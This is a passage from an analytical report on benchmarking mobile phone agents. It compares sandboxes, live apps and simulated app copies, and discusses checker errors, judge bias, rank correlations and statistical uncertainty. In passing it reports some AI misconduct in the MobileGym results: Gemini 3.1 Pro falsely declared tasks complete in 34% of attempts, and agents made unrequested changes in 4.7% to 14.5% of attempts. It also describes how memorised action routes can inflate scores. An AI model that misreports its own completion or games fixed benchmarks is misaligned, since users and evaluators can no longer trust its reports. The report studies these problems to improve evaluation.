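Gong and colleagues also took 20 tasks and made four variants of each: instructions in Chinese, reworded instructions, a dark theme and a tablet screen. Even the strongest agents almost never succeeded when conditions varied this way.

Developers can also make sandboxes harder as agents improve. In *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) added seven self-hosted apps, including ones for food delivery and travel booking. None of the eight models they tested completed more than 20% of the tasks in the hardest of four tiers.

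### A fixed starting state can be memorised

If every attempt at a task starts from the same state, an agent can succeed without looking at the screen. D'Oro and colleagues showed this by recording successful attempts by Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model, then replaying the same taps and typing without checking the screen. The replay completed 41.5% of the 96 MobileWorld tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro itself completed 32.7%.

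The replay can score higher than the model it was recorded from because the testers keep a successful recording from any of several attempts. Its expected score therefore equals the model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For example, a model that completes a task 30% of the time has a 76% chance of producing a working recording within four attempts.

A developer is unlikely to enter such a script on a leaderboard, but a model trained on attempts at the same tasks could memorise routes similarly. Random details make this harder, because a script that types "Dentist" fails when the title should be "Team lunch". The replay completed only 6.9% of tasks in D'Oro and colleagues' own test apps, which vary the data, the appearance and the opening screen, while the model completed 45.7%. AndroidWorld loses much of this protection if testers always use the same seed, as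 Rawles and colleagues did for their main results.

Random details can also make a task impossible or complete from the start, for example when the calendar already contains the event the agent is supposed to add. D'Oro and colleagues judge that AndroidWorld and MobileWorld only partly guard against such cases.

### When a state check rejects correct work

The best evidence on errors in state checks comes from desktop computers. OSWorld-Verified is a set of desktop tasks, each with a checking script. Cui and colleagues had people review Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at 361 of these tasks. They found no incorrect attempts among those the scripts had passed. Of the attempts the scripts had failed, one reviewer judged 37 correct and the other judged 35 correct, and they agreed on 34.

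The scripts gave the agent a success rate of 55.9%, or about 202 tasks. Adding the 34 raises it to 65.4%, so the scripts had rejected about one success in seven. Three examples show how this happened:

- The task was to change the language of the Chrome browser to Korean. The agent did it with a typed command instead of the settings menu, and the script rejected the result.
- The task was to name a photo after the mountain it showed. The agent chose "Mount Huashan", but the script accepted only a few other forms, such as "Mount Hua" and "Huashan Mountain".
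- The task was to add a column to a table that had columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, and the script looked only in column C.

The third case is debatable, since most people would expect the new column next to the others. In the first two, the agent did what the user asked in a way the script's author hadn't foreseen. The mouse task could fail in the same way if two suitable mice tied for the lowest price and the program accepted only one.

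State checks on phones make errors too. The callback fault in MobileWorld would fail even a perfect agent on those eight tasks, and MobileJudgeBench puts the accuracy of AndroidWorld's checks at 94.6%. If the desktop pattern holds for phones, state checks tend to understate success, whereas most of the VLM judges tested on live apps overstated it.

### The same ten models in a sandbox and on live apps

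The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (July 2026) gives scores for ten models on both MobileWorld's ordinary phone tasks (117 by its count) and the 409 live tasks of MobileWorld-Real, where five VLM judges vote on each attempt.

| Model | MobileWorld (%) | Rank | MobileWorld-Real (%) | Rank | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | 82.1 | 1 | 92.2 | 1 | +10.1 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2 | 2 | 88.7 | 2 | +15.5 |
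| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1 | 3 | 85.4 | 5 | +15.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5 | 4 | 84.7 | 6 | +17.2 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent 35B-A3B | 65.0 | 5 | 87.4 | 3 | +22.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 62.3 | 6 | 72.7 | 7 | +10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1 | 7 | 86.2 | 4 | +28.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6 | 8 | 62.6 | 8 | +7.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 43.9 | 9 | 32.4 | 10 | −11.5 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | 17.1 | 10 | 33.0 | 9 | +15.9 |

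With d as the difference between a model's two ranks, the squared differences add up to 24, and the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 24) / (10 × 99) = 0.85

Sandbox scores therefore predict the broad order well. The same two models lead both lists, and the same three are at the bottom. Alibaba trained its two Qwen-UI-Agent models partly on real phones, but leaving them out hardly changes the correlation (0.83).

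Most of the agreement comes from the large gaps between strong and weak models. Among the five models that scored 84% to 89% on the live tasks, the correlation is only 0.2. Four of these scored within 2.7 points of one another, or about 11 of the 409 tasks, so chance could easily reorder them.

Gemini's rise from seventh to fourth is probably not just chance. The report also scores the ten models on AndroidDaily, the other live set, where Gemini is also fourth. The rank correlation between the two live sets is 0.99, compared with 0.84 between MobileWorld and AndroidDaily. The live sets may agree so closely partly because the same company reported both, possibly with similar phones and judging. Still, some models seem better suited to live commercial apps than their sandbox scores suggest.

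### Why higher live scores don't show that live apps are easier

Nine of the ten models scored higher on the live tasks, and Gemini gained 28 points. Part of the rise may come from how the two benchmarks count success. Gemini's scores give a rough idea of how much, using error rates borrowed from other samples:

- **Checks.** If MobileWorld's programs rejected one success in seven, as the desktop scripts did, Gemini's true rate in the sandbox would be about 68% instead of 58.1%.
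- **Exclusions.** The live score leaves out environment errors, which people found in 4.4% of the attempts in AutoJudge's validation sample. Counting that share as failures would lower Gemini's live score from 86.2% to about 82%.
- **Judges.** For a model as strong as Gemini, AutoJudge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. For UI-Venus, correcting for them would lower the live score from 33.0% to about 26%, which removes almost half of its rise.

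The first two adjustments would cut Gemini's rise from 28 points to about 14. The rest could come from the tasks, the apps or the model's familiarity with them. MobileWorld was designed with long tasks that cross several apps, whereas MobileWorld-Real based its tasks on everyday needs.

Commercial apps could also be easier to use, since popular apps often have better interfaces and more shortcuts than open-source ones, as Rawles and colleagues point out. For example, an agent might find a "delete all" button in a popular app but have to delete notes one by one in AndroidWorld. But live apps also have more pop-ups, expired logins and changing content.

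The two published sets have different tasks, so comparing their scores can't separate these effects. Testers would need to give the same agents matching tasks in both settings. For example, they could set the mouse task in a self-hosted shop and in a commercial one, with the same step limit and the same judges.

### Which claims a sandbox can support

A sandbox is better than a live app for testing whether a change improved an agent. Favreau and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time and found that dividing the work among several agents added 21 points. In a live app, a difference between two runs could also come from a new advertisement or a sold-out product. For the same reason, a sandbox gives stronger evidence that a model improved between March and June, provided the tasks and app versions stayed the same and the developers didn't train the model on them.

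A sandbox is also better for measuring reliability, because testers can repeat a task 20 times from an identical start without filling real users' baskets or inboxes. They can also test actions that careful testers avoid on live apps, such as paying, deleting files or messaging a stranger, and then inspect the stored data for damage that never appeared on the screen.

Users can't infer from a sandbox score what share of requests an agent will complete in commercial apps. Gemini's sandbox and live scores differ by 28 points, and GUI-Owl's differ by 11 in the other direction, so no fixed correction would convert one score into the other. Sandbox scores also can't establish which of several closely matched agents is best for live use. Testers can add phone calls and pop-ups to a sandbox, but only ones they have thought of, and they can't reproduce an app owner's security controls without knowing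 how those work. An agent that pays correctly in Mall4Uni can evidently follow a checkout process, but testers would have to run it in Taobao to learn whether it can pay there, and Taobao may not allow that.

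## Can simulated copies of commercial apps replace the live ones?

Testers can read all the data in a self-hosted shop such as Mall4Uni, but its pages differ from those of Taobao or Amazon. A simulated copy gives testers the same access, and its screens imitate those of a commercial app. Coding models have made such copies fairly quick to build. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical everyday app took three to four person-days to build, and that all 28 of its apps took about 60 person-days.

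### How teams build a copy

To build each app copy in *APPSim-Bench*, people first decide which data the tasks need. The WeChat copy, for example, stores a user's name, picture and status, but not the time of the last login. They then plan the pages and the links between them, and give the plan to a coding model with screenshots of the real app. The model writes a first version, and people try it out and have the faults corrected. None of the ten pages in the Uber Eats copy was right at first. Over 23 rounds of correction, reviewers fixed the quantities shown in the basket and made the stores on the map respond to taps. Pages that no task needs show only a notice that they are under development.

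Other teams leave more of the work to the model. In *ScaleWoB* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a product description, builds the app as a web page and reviews its own work. It repeated this cycle 15 times to copy the Chinese video app iQIYI. The model then adds the tasks and the programs that check them. An agent attempts every task, and people examine the failures to see whether the agent or the app caused them.

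In *PhoneWorld*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) start from recordings of people using the real app. They count how often people visit each page and have the model build the most visited pages first.

For iOSWorld, Jang and colleagues built 26 iPhone apps with invented names, such as QuickBite for food delivery and MyBank for banking. The apps all belong to one fictional owner, Jordan Avery. If Jordan orders a meal in QuickBite, the charge appears in MyBank and the receipt in the email app. The agent can therefore be given tasks that depend on personal history, such as working out Jordan's usual commute and requesting a ride along it. Keeping so much data consistent is difficult, and the team had to correct 44 of its 175 draft tasks, some of which mentioned flights that didn't exist.

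### Tasks, starting states and checks in APPSim-Bench

*APPSim-Bench* has 557 tasks in 17 apps, divided almost equally between Chinese apps such as JD.com and English-language ones such as Amazon. The tasks are based on everyday uses described by 15 volunteers. About half (282) take a person at most five steps, and 135 take at least 11. Before each task, a program resets the app to that task's starting data, so every agent sees the same products, messages and prices.

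If a task requires the agent to change something, such as by sending a message, a program looks for the change in the stored data. If the agent has to answer a question, a program compares its answer with the correct one. Some tasks require both checks.

In one Amazon task, the agent must report the cheapest electronic item in a basket of 12, so it has to scroll to the end to be sure. The correct answer is a Marshall speaker at $199.99, and the program checks for both the name and the price. Another task asks for the total price of the three most expensive items in a long basket. The correct total is $3,118.98, but none of the 19 agents got it right. Every total they reported was too low, probably because they stopped scrolling too early.

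The reviewers tested the checks with correct attempts and deliberate failures, and found no errors. Still, the best agents completed only 12.5% of the WhatsApp tasks, compared with 55% of the Amazon tasks, although both sets have the same mix of short and long tasks. The WhatsApp tasks may be harder for some other reason, but a fault in the simulated app could produce the same scores. Running those tasks in the real WhatsApp would help show which explanation is right.

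### Five sets of copies

| Set | Apps | Test tasks | How success is checked | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPSim-Bench | 17 | 557 | Program checks stored data, the answer or both | 50.3% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| ScaleWoB | 63 | 120 | Program checks stored data, and the answer in 46 tasks | 42.5% (Seed 1.8) |
| MobileGym | 28, including 16 system apps | 256 templates | Program checks the stored data, including answers entered in a form | 58.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
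| PhoneWorld | 34 | 120 | Program checks a database (71 tasks) or the answer (49) | 94.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| iOSWorld | 26 | 133 | VLM judge reads the trajectory | 51.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Claude Opus 4.6 used the accessibility tree to get its score on iOSWorld. With screenshots alone, it completed 26.3% of the tasks, and no agent completed more than 28.6%.

A program that can read an app's data may still miss an agent's mistakes. In one ScaleWoB task, the agent has to buy a book and have it sent to a new address, with "TestUser" as the recipient. The checking program looks for an order for the book and checks that the address contains that name. It would pass an agent that also ordered a second item by mistake, although Liu and colleagues describe their checks as perfectly precise.

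MobileGym can catch such mistakes because it stores the state of the whole simulated phone as structured text and compares the text from before and after each attempt. Any change that the task didn't call for counts as a side effect. Wu and colleagues found side effects in 4.7% to 14.5% of attempts, depending on the agent. The most successful agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caused them in 5.5% of its attempts, while the third most successful, Qwen3.6-Plus, had the highest rate. Gemini also falsely declared the task complete in 34.0% of its attempts, which made up most of its failures.

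Testing is also faster with MobileGym's copies, which run in a web browser. One server ran 256 of them at once and finished the whole test in about six minutes, while a live test can take days.

### The mouse task in a copied shop

In a copy, the testers decide which mouse is the cheapest suitable one. They can also add products that reveal which part of the instruction an agent ignored. A small set might look like this:

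| Product | Price | Rating | Delivers to the address | What it means if the agent adds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse mat | $4 | 4.6 | Yes | It didn't check the type of product |
| Wireless mouse A | $6 | 3.4 | Yes | It ignored or misread the rating |
| Wireless mouse B | $7 | 4.5 | No | It didn't check the delivery address |
| Wireless mouse C | $9 | 4.3 | Yes | It chose correctly |
| Wireless mouse D | $12 | 4.8 | Yes | It didn't find the lowest price |

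If the basket starts empty, the attempt succeeds when two conditions hold:

Basket afterwards = {mouse C: 1}

Orders afterwards = orders before

A program can check both without a screenshot, a judge or a second search of the shop. The agent can take any route, and it doesn't need to open the basket at the end. The testers can also remove the ambiguity in "cheapest" by giving every product the same delivery charge.

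MobileGym includes a similar task in its copy of eBay. The user asks which new Sony Bluetooth headset shipped from Japan is cheapest and what it costs with shipping. The task is in the hardest of four levels, where Gemini completed 21.9% of the tasks and no other agent completed more than 6.2%.

But the copied shop leaves out much of what makes the live task difficult. The results stay in the same order between runs, the login never expires, no CAPTCHA appears and the app is never redesigned. The advertisement at step 7 is also missing unless the testers add one, in which case they choose how clearly to label it. In a live shop, the owner makes that choice and may change it at any time. Wu and colleagues say their system could insert changing content of this kind, but they leave it for future work.

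Like other sandboxes, a copy lets agents make payments safely, so testers can see how an agent behaves before giving it a real bank card. MobileGym has seven separate payment tasks, including transferring money and renewing a subscription, and Gemini completed 64.3% of its attempts at them. MobileGym reports no sign that any agent explicitly refused a payment or another high-risk action.

### Do copies look and work like the originals?

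A team that calls its copy of an app faithful may mean that the copy looks like the original, that agents rank in the same order on both, or that agents succeed about as often in the copy as in the live app. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

The most direct evidence is about appearance. For *APPSim-Bench*, seven people saw matching screens from a real app and its copy and were asked which was real. In 510 comparisons of single screenshots, they were undecided 46% of the time and right 81% of the time when they chose. With sequences of screens, they were undecided less often (36%) and right more often when they chose (85%). The copies therefore look similar to the originals, but people who chose could usually tell them apart.

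Simulated copies can include most of the pages people visit without reproducing all of their functions. For PhoneWorld, Liu and colleagues compared four copies with 963 recordings of the original apps and weighted each page by how often people visited it. The copies contained pages that accounted for 97.7% of visits. Pages that an agent could reach and use accounted for 92.4%, and those whose main functions also worked accounted for 73.0%. In one app, that last figure was 51.0%. An agent that follows a common route may encounter few differences, but one that explores will soon reach something that doesn't work.

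Unfinished pages could also help an agent by showing that it has taken a wrong turn. APPSim-Bench checked 654 attempts and found 28 in which the agent reached such a page and still succeeded. Even if the hint caused all 28 successes, it would have raised the success rate by only 4.3 percentage points. A copy may also be easier in ways this figure doesn't cover, such as having no advertisements.

### Do copies rank agents in the same order?

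Liu and colleagues tested whether ScaleWoB's simulated apps can stand in for live ones by running five agents in the copies and on 20 similar tasks in 17 real apps, where people checked the results. The real tasks included finding public transport to a street in Beijing and comparing flights over three days. The agents ranked in the same order in both tests: Seed 1.8, Gemini 3 Pro, UI-TARS-1.5, MAI-UI and GUI-Owl-1.5. In the copies, the first three attempted all 120 tasks, but MAI-UI and GUI-Owl-1.5 attempted only the 74 that didn't require an answer in a set format, because they had failed to produce that format in early trials. Counting only those 74 tasks for every agent doesn't change the order in the copies.

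If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be one in 120, so the copies measured something that also matters in real apps. GUI-Owl-1.5 ranked last in both tests, although it had narrowly ranked first on AndroidWorld. But with only 20 real tasks, one success changes an agent's score by five percentage points, and the top two agents were less than five points apart in the copies. The match is therefore much stronger evidence for the broad order than for the order of agents with close scores. The tasks were also similar rather than identical, so the test can't show how any particular copy compares with its original.

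*Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) tests the same agents on iOSWorld, which uses imitation iPhone apps, and on UINavBench, which has 116 tasks in 36 real iPhone apps filled with user data. The two benchmarks have different apps and tasks, so a difference in scores wouldn't isolate the effect of using copies.

Copies are less reliable for ranking models once developers train on them. For PhoneWorld, Liu and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of attempts in AndroidWorld and in their copies, and another on the same amount of data from the copies alone. A leaderboard based on the copies would have ranked the second model first, with 73.3% against 65.0%. But on AndroidWorld the second model scored far lower, with 46.6% against 71.6%, and both models matched the same share of actions recorded on real phones (33.2%).

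### Do success rates carry over?

The best evidence comes from a training experiment with MobileGym. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 160 tasks in the copies. Before and after training, they tested the model on different tasks, both in the copies and in the original apps on a real phone.

| Tasks completed (%) | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
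|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, all 256 test tasks | 9.4 | 22.2 | 12.8 |
| Copies, 59 selected tasks | 33.9 | 76.7 | 42.8 |
| Real phone, the same 59 tasks | 32.2 | 72.9 | 40.7 |

The team's headline figure is the share of the simulated gain that remained on the real phone:

40.7 / 42.8 = 95.1%

This figure covers only 59 of the 256 tasks, and the team chose them by their results in the copies. Each version of the model had attempted every task there four times. The team left out the 189 tasks on which neither version had succeeded more than once. Of the remaining 67, training had clearly helped on 26, the model could usually do 21 already, and 20 were in between. The team then dropped eight of the 67 because it couldn't run them safely or in an equivalent form on the phone.

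Leaving out tasks that the model can't do is a reasonable way to save work when testing whether a gain carries over to the phone. As a check, the team ran 15 of the 189 such tasks on the phone, and both versions failed all of them. But the 40.7-point gain on the 59 tasks doesn't represent phone tasks in general. If the model gained nothing on the 189 tasks, and as much on the eight dropped tasks as on the 59, its gain over the whole test would be about 11 points.

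The 95.1% is also less precise than it looks. On the phone, each version attempted each task once, and successes rose from 19 to 43. If we treat the attempts as independent, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 57 percentage points, or 57% to 134% of the simulated gain. Training in the copies almost certainly helped on the real phone, but we can't conclude from this experiment that nearly all of the benefit carried over.

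One task on Reddit illustrates what the model may have learned. The real community required a tag on every post, a rule the model hadn't encountered in training. Before training, the model tapped the greyed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps. After training, it identified the tag as required, added one and published the post in 22 steps.

The success rates were also close. Before training, the rate on the phone was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the copies, and after training it was 3.8 points lower. The gaps were small partly because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. In the copies, an agent had to enter its answer to a question in a form, while on the phone it could just state the answer. On 12 of the question tasks, the untrained model succeeded 2.1% of the time in the copies and 25.0% on the phone. On the other 47 tasks, by our calculation, the phone rate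 was about eight points lower than the rate in the copies before training and six points lower afterwards.

For one small model, on selected tasks, the copies predicted the real success rate fairly well. The eight tasks that the team dropped included irreversible account changes and tasks that needed a particular history. Testers need copies most for tasks like these, but there are no live results to check the copies against.

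PhoneWorld adds weaker evidence that training in copies helps. Liu and colleagues gave two versions of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning. One trained only in real apps, and the other split its training evenly between real apps and copies. People then judged their performance on 150 tasks on real phones. The version trained only in real apps completed 61 tasks and the other completed 68, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a reliable gain wouldn't show that scores in the copies predict live scores, because an agent can learn useful skills in a copy that is much easier than the original app.

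An agent's scores also vary too much between sets of copies for all of them to be good estimates of its live success rate. UI-Venus-1.5-8B completed 56.7% of the tasks in PhoneWorld and 15.4% in MobileGym. Both sets imitate popular consumer apps, but their tasks differ in difficulty. Developers can use copies to find weaknesses and to distinguish clearly better agents from worse ones, but they can't tell customers that an agent that completes 57% of the tasks in a set of copies will complete 57% of their requests.

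Only a test that runs the same agents on the same tasks in both the live and simulated apps could show how closely the success rates agree. The testers would have to choose the tasks before seeing any results. For the mouse task, they could copy the live shop's current products and prices into the simulated shop on the morning of the test, so that the same mouse is correct in both.

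## How far can published scores be compared?

Two live test sets can differ as much as a copied app differs from its original, even when they share a name. The clearest case is AndroidDaily, which has 350 live tasks in the version Sui and colleagues used in May 2026. They reported that the best of 12 models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 62.0% of them. In July, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* reported a score of 97.5% on AndroidDaily for Alibaba's own agent, and five other models in its table scored above 92%.

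The May results show how much a score depends on the mix of tasks. In the table below, a constraint is a condition the agent must meet, such as the minimum rating in the mouse task.

| Tasks completed in May (%) | Gemini 3 Flash | UI-TARS-1.5 | Step-GUI-8B | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two constraints | 69.4 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 33.6 |
| Three or more constraints | 58.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 | 15.1 |
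| One app at most | 62.7 | 47.1 | 33.3 | 25.5 |
| Two or more apps | 59.5 | 24.3 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| All tasks | 62.0 | 42.3 | 29.1 | 21.6 |

If a tester kept only the tasks with up to two constraints, UI-TARS-1.5's score would rise by 12 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by seven. The choice of tasks therefore affects the gap between agents as well as their individual scores.

### One name, several tests

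UI-TARS-1.5 has four different AndroidDaily scores, and StepFun's researchers helped publish all of them. The first appears in *Local-Deployable GELab-Zero-4B Masters Android Apps*, StepFun's release page for a small phone agent.

| Source | What the agent had to do | UI-TARS-1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StepFun, release page | Predict 3,146 recorded actions | 47.0 |
| *Step-GUI Technical Report* | Predict 3,146 recorded actions | 67.69 |
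| *Step-GUI Technical Report* | Complete 235 live tasks | 56.64 |
| Sui and colleagues | Complete 350 live tasks | 42.3 |

The two offline scores differ by 21 points. Both test sets have 3,146 actions, but the sets aren't identical. The release page lists seven types of action totalling 3,146, with no long presses, while the later report includes long presses as an eighth type. The page also lists 93 swipes, whereas the report's percentages imply 77. If UI-TARS-1.5 had matched its second-set accuracy on each type of action, it would have scored about 60% on the first set. The mix of actions therefore explains about a third of the difference. Changes in the prompt, the scoring rules or the accepted answers could account for the rest.

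The live test changed as well. UI-TARS-1.5's score fell by 14 points between the 235-task version and the 350-task version, and Step-GUI-8B's fell by 23. The later tasks may be harder, but the judge also changed. The earlier version used a language model that its report doesn't describe in detail, while the later version used GRADE. *AndroidDaily Dataset*, the benchmark's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, describes the set with 235 live tasks, so anyone looking for the benchmark can easily pick up the older version.

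### From 62.0% to 97.5%

Part of the rise in scores between May and July must come from newer models. No model appears in both lists, so the closest comparison is between related models.

| Model family | Version in May | Score (%) | Version in July | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 3 Pro | 58.6 | 3.1 Pro | 93.8 |
| Seed 2 | 2.0 Pro | 45.4 | 2.1 Pro | 95.2 |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 8B | 22.9 | 30B-A3B | 61.7 |
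| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 32B-Think | 21.6 | 32B-Instruct | 60.9 |

Seed gained 50 points here. On the MobileWorld sandbox, where Alibaba lists both versions, the same upgrade raised the score by only ten points, from 63.2% to 73.2%. UI-Venus used a larger model in July, but in the May test the larger models in other families scored only slightly higher than the smaller ones, by 0.6 points for Step-GUI and 2.6 for GUI-Owl. The Think and Instruct versions of GUI-Owl are the same size. As their names indicate, the Think version reasons at length before it acts and the Instruct version answers more directly. That difference could affect the scores, but 39 points is a very large gap for such a change.

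The AndroidDaily score for GELab-Zero-4B-preview in Alibaba's July table almost certainly comes from the offline test, not the live one. Alibaba lists 73.4%, the same figure StepFun's release page gives for the model on recorded actions. The page also describes the 235 live tasks but gives no live score for GELab-Zero. In Alibaba's table, the model completes only 31.3% of MobileWorld-Real, 42 points below its AndroidDaily score and the widest such gap in the table. An offline score listed among live ones would produce a gap like that. The next widest gaps, between 28 and 29 points, belong to UI-Venus and GUI-Owl, so their scores may also have come from somewhere else. Alibaba writes that it uses officially reported results when the settings are directly comparable and reruns the test when they aren't, but the table doesn't mark which scores are which. Alibaba did run at least one other model,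 Qwen 3.7 Plus, on AndroidDaily itself, because it reviewed all of that model's failed attempts.

Alibaba probably scored its July results with AutoJudge rather than GRADE, the judge used in the May paper. Its report says that it follows each benchmark's official scoring unless otherwise stated, but also that it applied AutoJudge to all the systems it tested on real phones. The scores are more consistent with AutoJudge. At the error rates measured in May, GRADE would fail 11.7% of successful attempts, so even a perfect agent would score only about 88%, and six of the July scores are higher than that. AutoJudge rejects about 3% of successes, so a perfect agent would score about 97%.

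The July scores may also leave out some attempts. Only four of the 12 match a whole number of successes out of 350, about as many as would match by chance. Alibaba may have excluded attempts with environment errors, as it did on MobileWorld-Real, but averaging over several runs would also explain the mismatch.

A rough calculation for GUI-Owl shows how far these causes go:

- **Judge.** Correcting the May score of 21.6% for GRADE's average errors gives a true rate of about 11.5%. AutoJudge, at its own error rates, would then report about 20%. Changing the judge doesn't help.
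- **Exclusions.** To lift 21.6% to 60.9% by exclusion alone, Alibaba would have had to drop nearly two-thirds of the attempts. In AutoJudge's validation sample, people found environment errors in 4.4%.
- **Task set.** If Alibaba used the older 235 tasks, and GUI-Owl gained as much from them as Step-GUI-8B did, its score would be about 45%. Excluding 4.4% of the attempts would bring it to 47%.
- **Limits.** At 25.6 seconds per step, GUI-Owl-32B-Think would normally have reached the May test's step limit before its time limit, and a higher step limit added only 3.4 points for Qwen-UI-Agent on MobileWorld.

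Even on generous assumptions, about 14 points remain unexplained. The Instruct version may actually be better, or Alibaba, which develops GUI-Owl, may have run it with a more suitable program. The score may also come from an offline test. The sources don't show which explanation is right. Rerunning one May model under the July conditions would have been more informative than this arithmetic.

The July scores leave little room to measure further progress. AutoJudge would give a perfect agent about 97%, so Qwen-UI-Agent's 97.5% is indistinguishable from a perfect agent's score. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, counts AndroidDaily among the benchmarks that "quietly saturate". But agents still fail many harder phone tasks. A month after Alibaba's report, Zhu and colleagues, several of whom also work at Alibaba, published their sandbox test, in which no model completed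 more than 20% of the hardest tasks. Even with partial credit, the best average on those tasks was 45.27 out of 100.

### How much of a difference is chance?

Even when two scores come from the same test, a limited number of tasks leaves some uncertainty. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.0% on 350 tasks, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The 95% margin is about five points either way, so its underlying success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 67%. The margin is wider for smaller groups of tasks. On tasks that use two or more apps, Gemini 3 Flash scored 59.5%. The published percentages suggest there were 74 of these tasks, which gives a margin of about 11 points either way.

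Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro by 3.4 points overall, or 12 tasks. The margin of error on that difference is about seven points, so their order could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash's lead of almost 16 points over Seed1.8 is too large to be explained that way.

On MobileWorld-Real, Qwen-UI-Agent scored 92.2% and Seed 2.1 Pro 88.7%. If all 409 tasks counted for both, the standard error of the difference is:

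√(0.922 × 0.078 / 409 + 0.887 × 0.113 / 409) = 0.0205

The 3.5-point lead therefore has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 7.5 points. Qwen-UI-Agent is probably better on tasks like these, but the lead is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even before we allow for AutoJudge's errors.

This calculation treats the two sets of attempts as unrelated, although both agents did the same tasks. A paired comparison uses that fact. It ignores the tasks that both agents completed and those that both failed, and looks only at the rest. Let b be the number of tasks that only Qwen-UI-Agent completed, and c the number that only Seed completed:

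z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above 1.96 corresponds to the same 95% standard. Qwen-UI-Agent failed roughly 32 tasks and Seed roughly 46, so b − c is about 14. Whether z exceeds 1.96 depends on how many tasks both agents failed.

| Tasks both failed | b | c | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 28 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 26 | 12 | 2.27 |
| 30 | 16 | 2 | 3.30 |

If the two agents' failures were unrelated, they would share about four failed tasks, and Qwen-UI-Agent's lead would remain unclear. Twenty shared failures would make the lead fairly convincing. Agents tend to fail the same hard tasks, so comparing the two task by task might well favour Qwen-UI-Agent, but readers need the result of every task to find out.

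Running a benchmark several times measures an agent's performance on those tasks more precisely, but helps much less in estimating how it would do on other tasks of the same kind. Suppose an agent always completes half of AndroidDaily's 350 tasks, never completes 26%, and completes each of the other 24% half of the time. Its expected score is 62%, and its score on a single run will typically be within 2.6 points of that. Averaging five runs reduces this margin to 1.1 points, which helps a lot in comparing two agents on these tasks. But the margin for other tasks of the same kind only falls from 5.1 points to 4.5, and reducing it much further requires more tasks. Sui and colleagues suggest repeating a representative part of AndroidDaily, which would at least show how much scores vary from run to run.

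### Developers test their own agents

Many of the teams that build these tests also build agents. StepFun's researchers did most of the work on AndroidDaily, Alibaba built MobileWorld-Real, and Vivo built MobileGUI-VBench. Conference slides by Gong and colleagues show that VenusBench-Mobile, another phone benchmark, comes from Ant Group, whose Venus team makes the UI-Venus agent.

A developer that tests its own agent against competitors can gain an advantage without cheating. Alibaba says it kept MobileWorld-Real's tasks and recorded attempts out of its training data. However, it trained its agent on the same system of over 100 phones that runs the test, so the agent had practised with similar devices, accounts and interruptions. The developer also chooses the tasks and sets up its competitors' models, which it knows less well than its own.

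Developers' agents sometimes, but not always, come first on their own tests. Qwen-UI-Agent came first on Alibaba's test, and vivo's BlueLM-GUI came first on vivo's, with 87.4 points, 5.1 ahead of the best closed model. But StepFun's two agents finished seventh and eighth of 12 on its own test, AndroidDaily, in May, which is some evidence against favouritism. Sui and colleagues also took reasonable precautions, using each model's official instructions where these existed and otherwise adjusting the setup until the model did as well as it could.

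Scores can also be hard to compare across versions of the same benchmark. The benchmark in Vivo's report has quotas for each kind of task, and when agents become too good at it, the team plans to change the quotas and generate a harder version. This is a sensible way to keep the test useful, but a score of 87.4 on one version and 80 on the next wouldn't show that an agent had become worse, so every score needs a version number.

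Sui and colleagues release AndroidDaily's task definitions, guidelines and evaluation code, but not the recorded attempts, which contain screenshots from real accounts. Another team can therefore rerun the test, but only on apps that have since changed. It can't check the verdicts that the May scores are based on.

### An outside comparison

SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that evaluates AI models, tested six phone agents built by others for its June 2026 list. According to *AI手机智能体实测成绩单出炉* (CNMO, 2026), all six controlled the phone through Android Debug Bridge (ADB) and received only screenshots as input. SuperCLUE measured how well they understood the request, read the screen and carried out long tasks. The hardest tasks made up the largest share of the test.

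| Agent | Developer | Tasks completed (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebula-Pilot V1.0 | ZTE | 93 | 10.83 |
| Mobile-Agent-3.5 | Alibaba | 59 | 12.15 |
| MAI-UI | Alibaba | 56 | 17.23 |
| GELab-Zero | StepFun | 35 | 16.75 |
| UI-TARS (7B) | ByteDance | 18 | 20.62 |

The sixth, Zhipu's Open-AutoGLM, came second in the overall ranking, 18 points behind ZTE. That ranking uses points, not completed tasks. ZTE's agent had 91.29 points, close to its completion rate, but GELab-Zero had 54.26 points and completed only 35% of the tasks. In one task, the agent had to find the nearest branch of the restaurant chain Haidilao in Amap, start navigation, and share its live location with a WeChat group. GELab-Zero chose a branch that wasn't the nearest and sent a fixed location. It failed the task but still received 53.85 points, or 7/13 of 100, after taking 13 steps. The points seem to reward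 correct steps, so a reader who compared them with AndroidDaily's success rates would overestimate the weaker agents.

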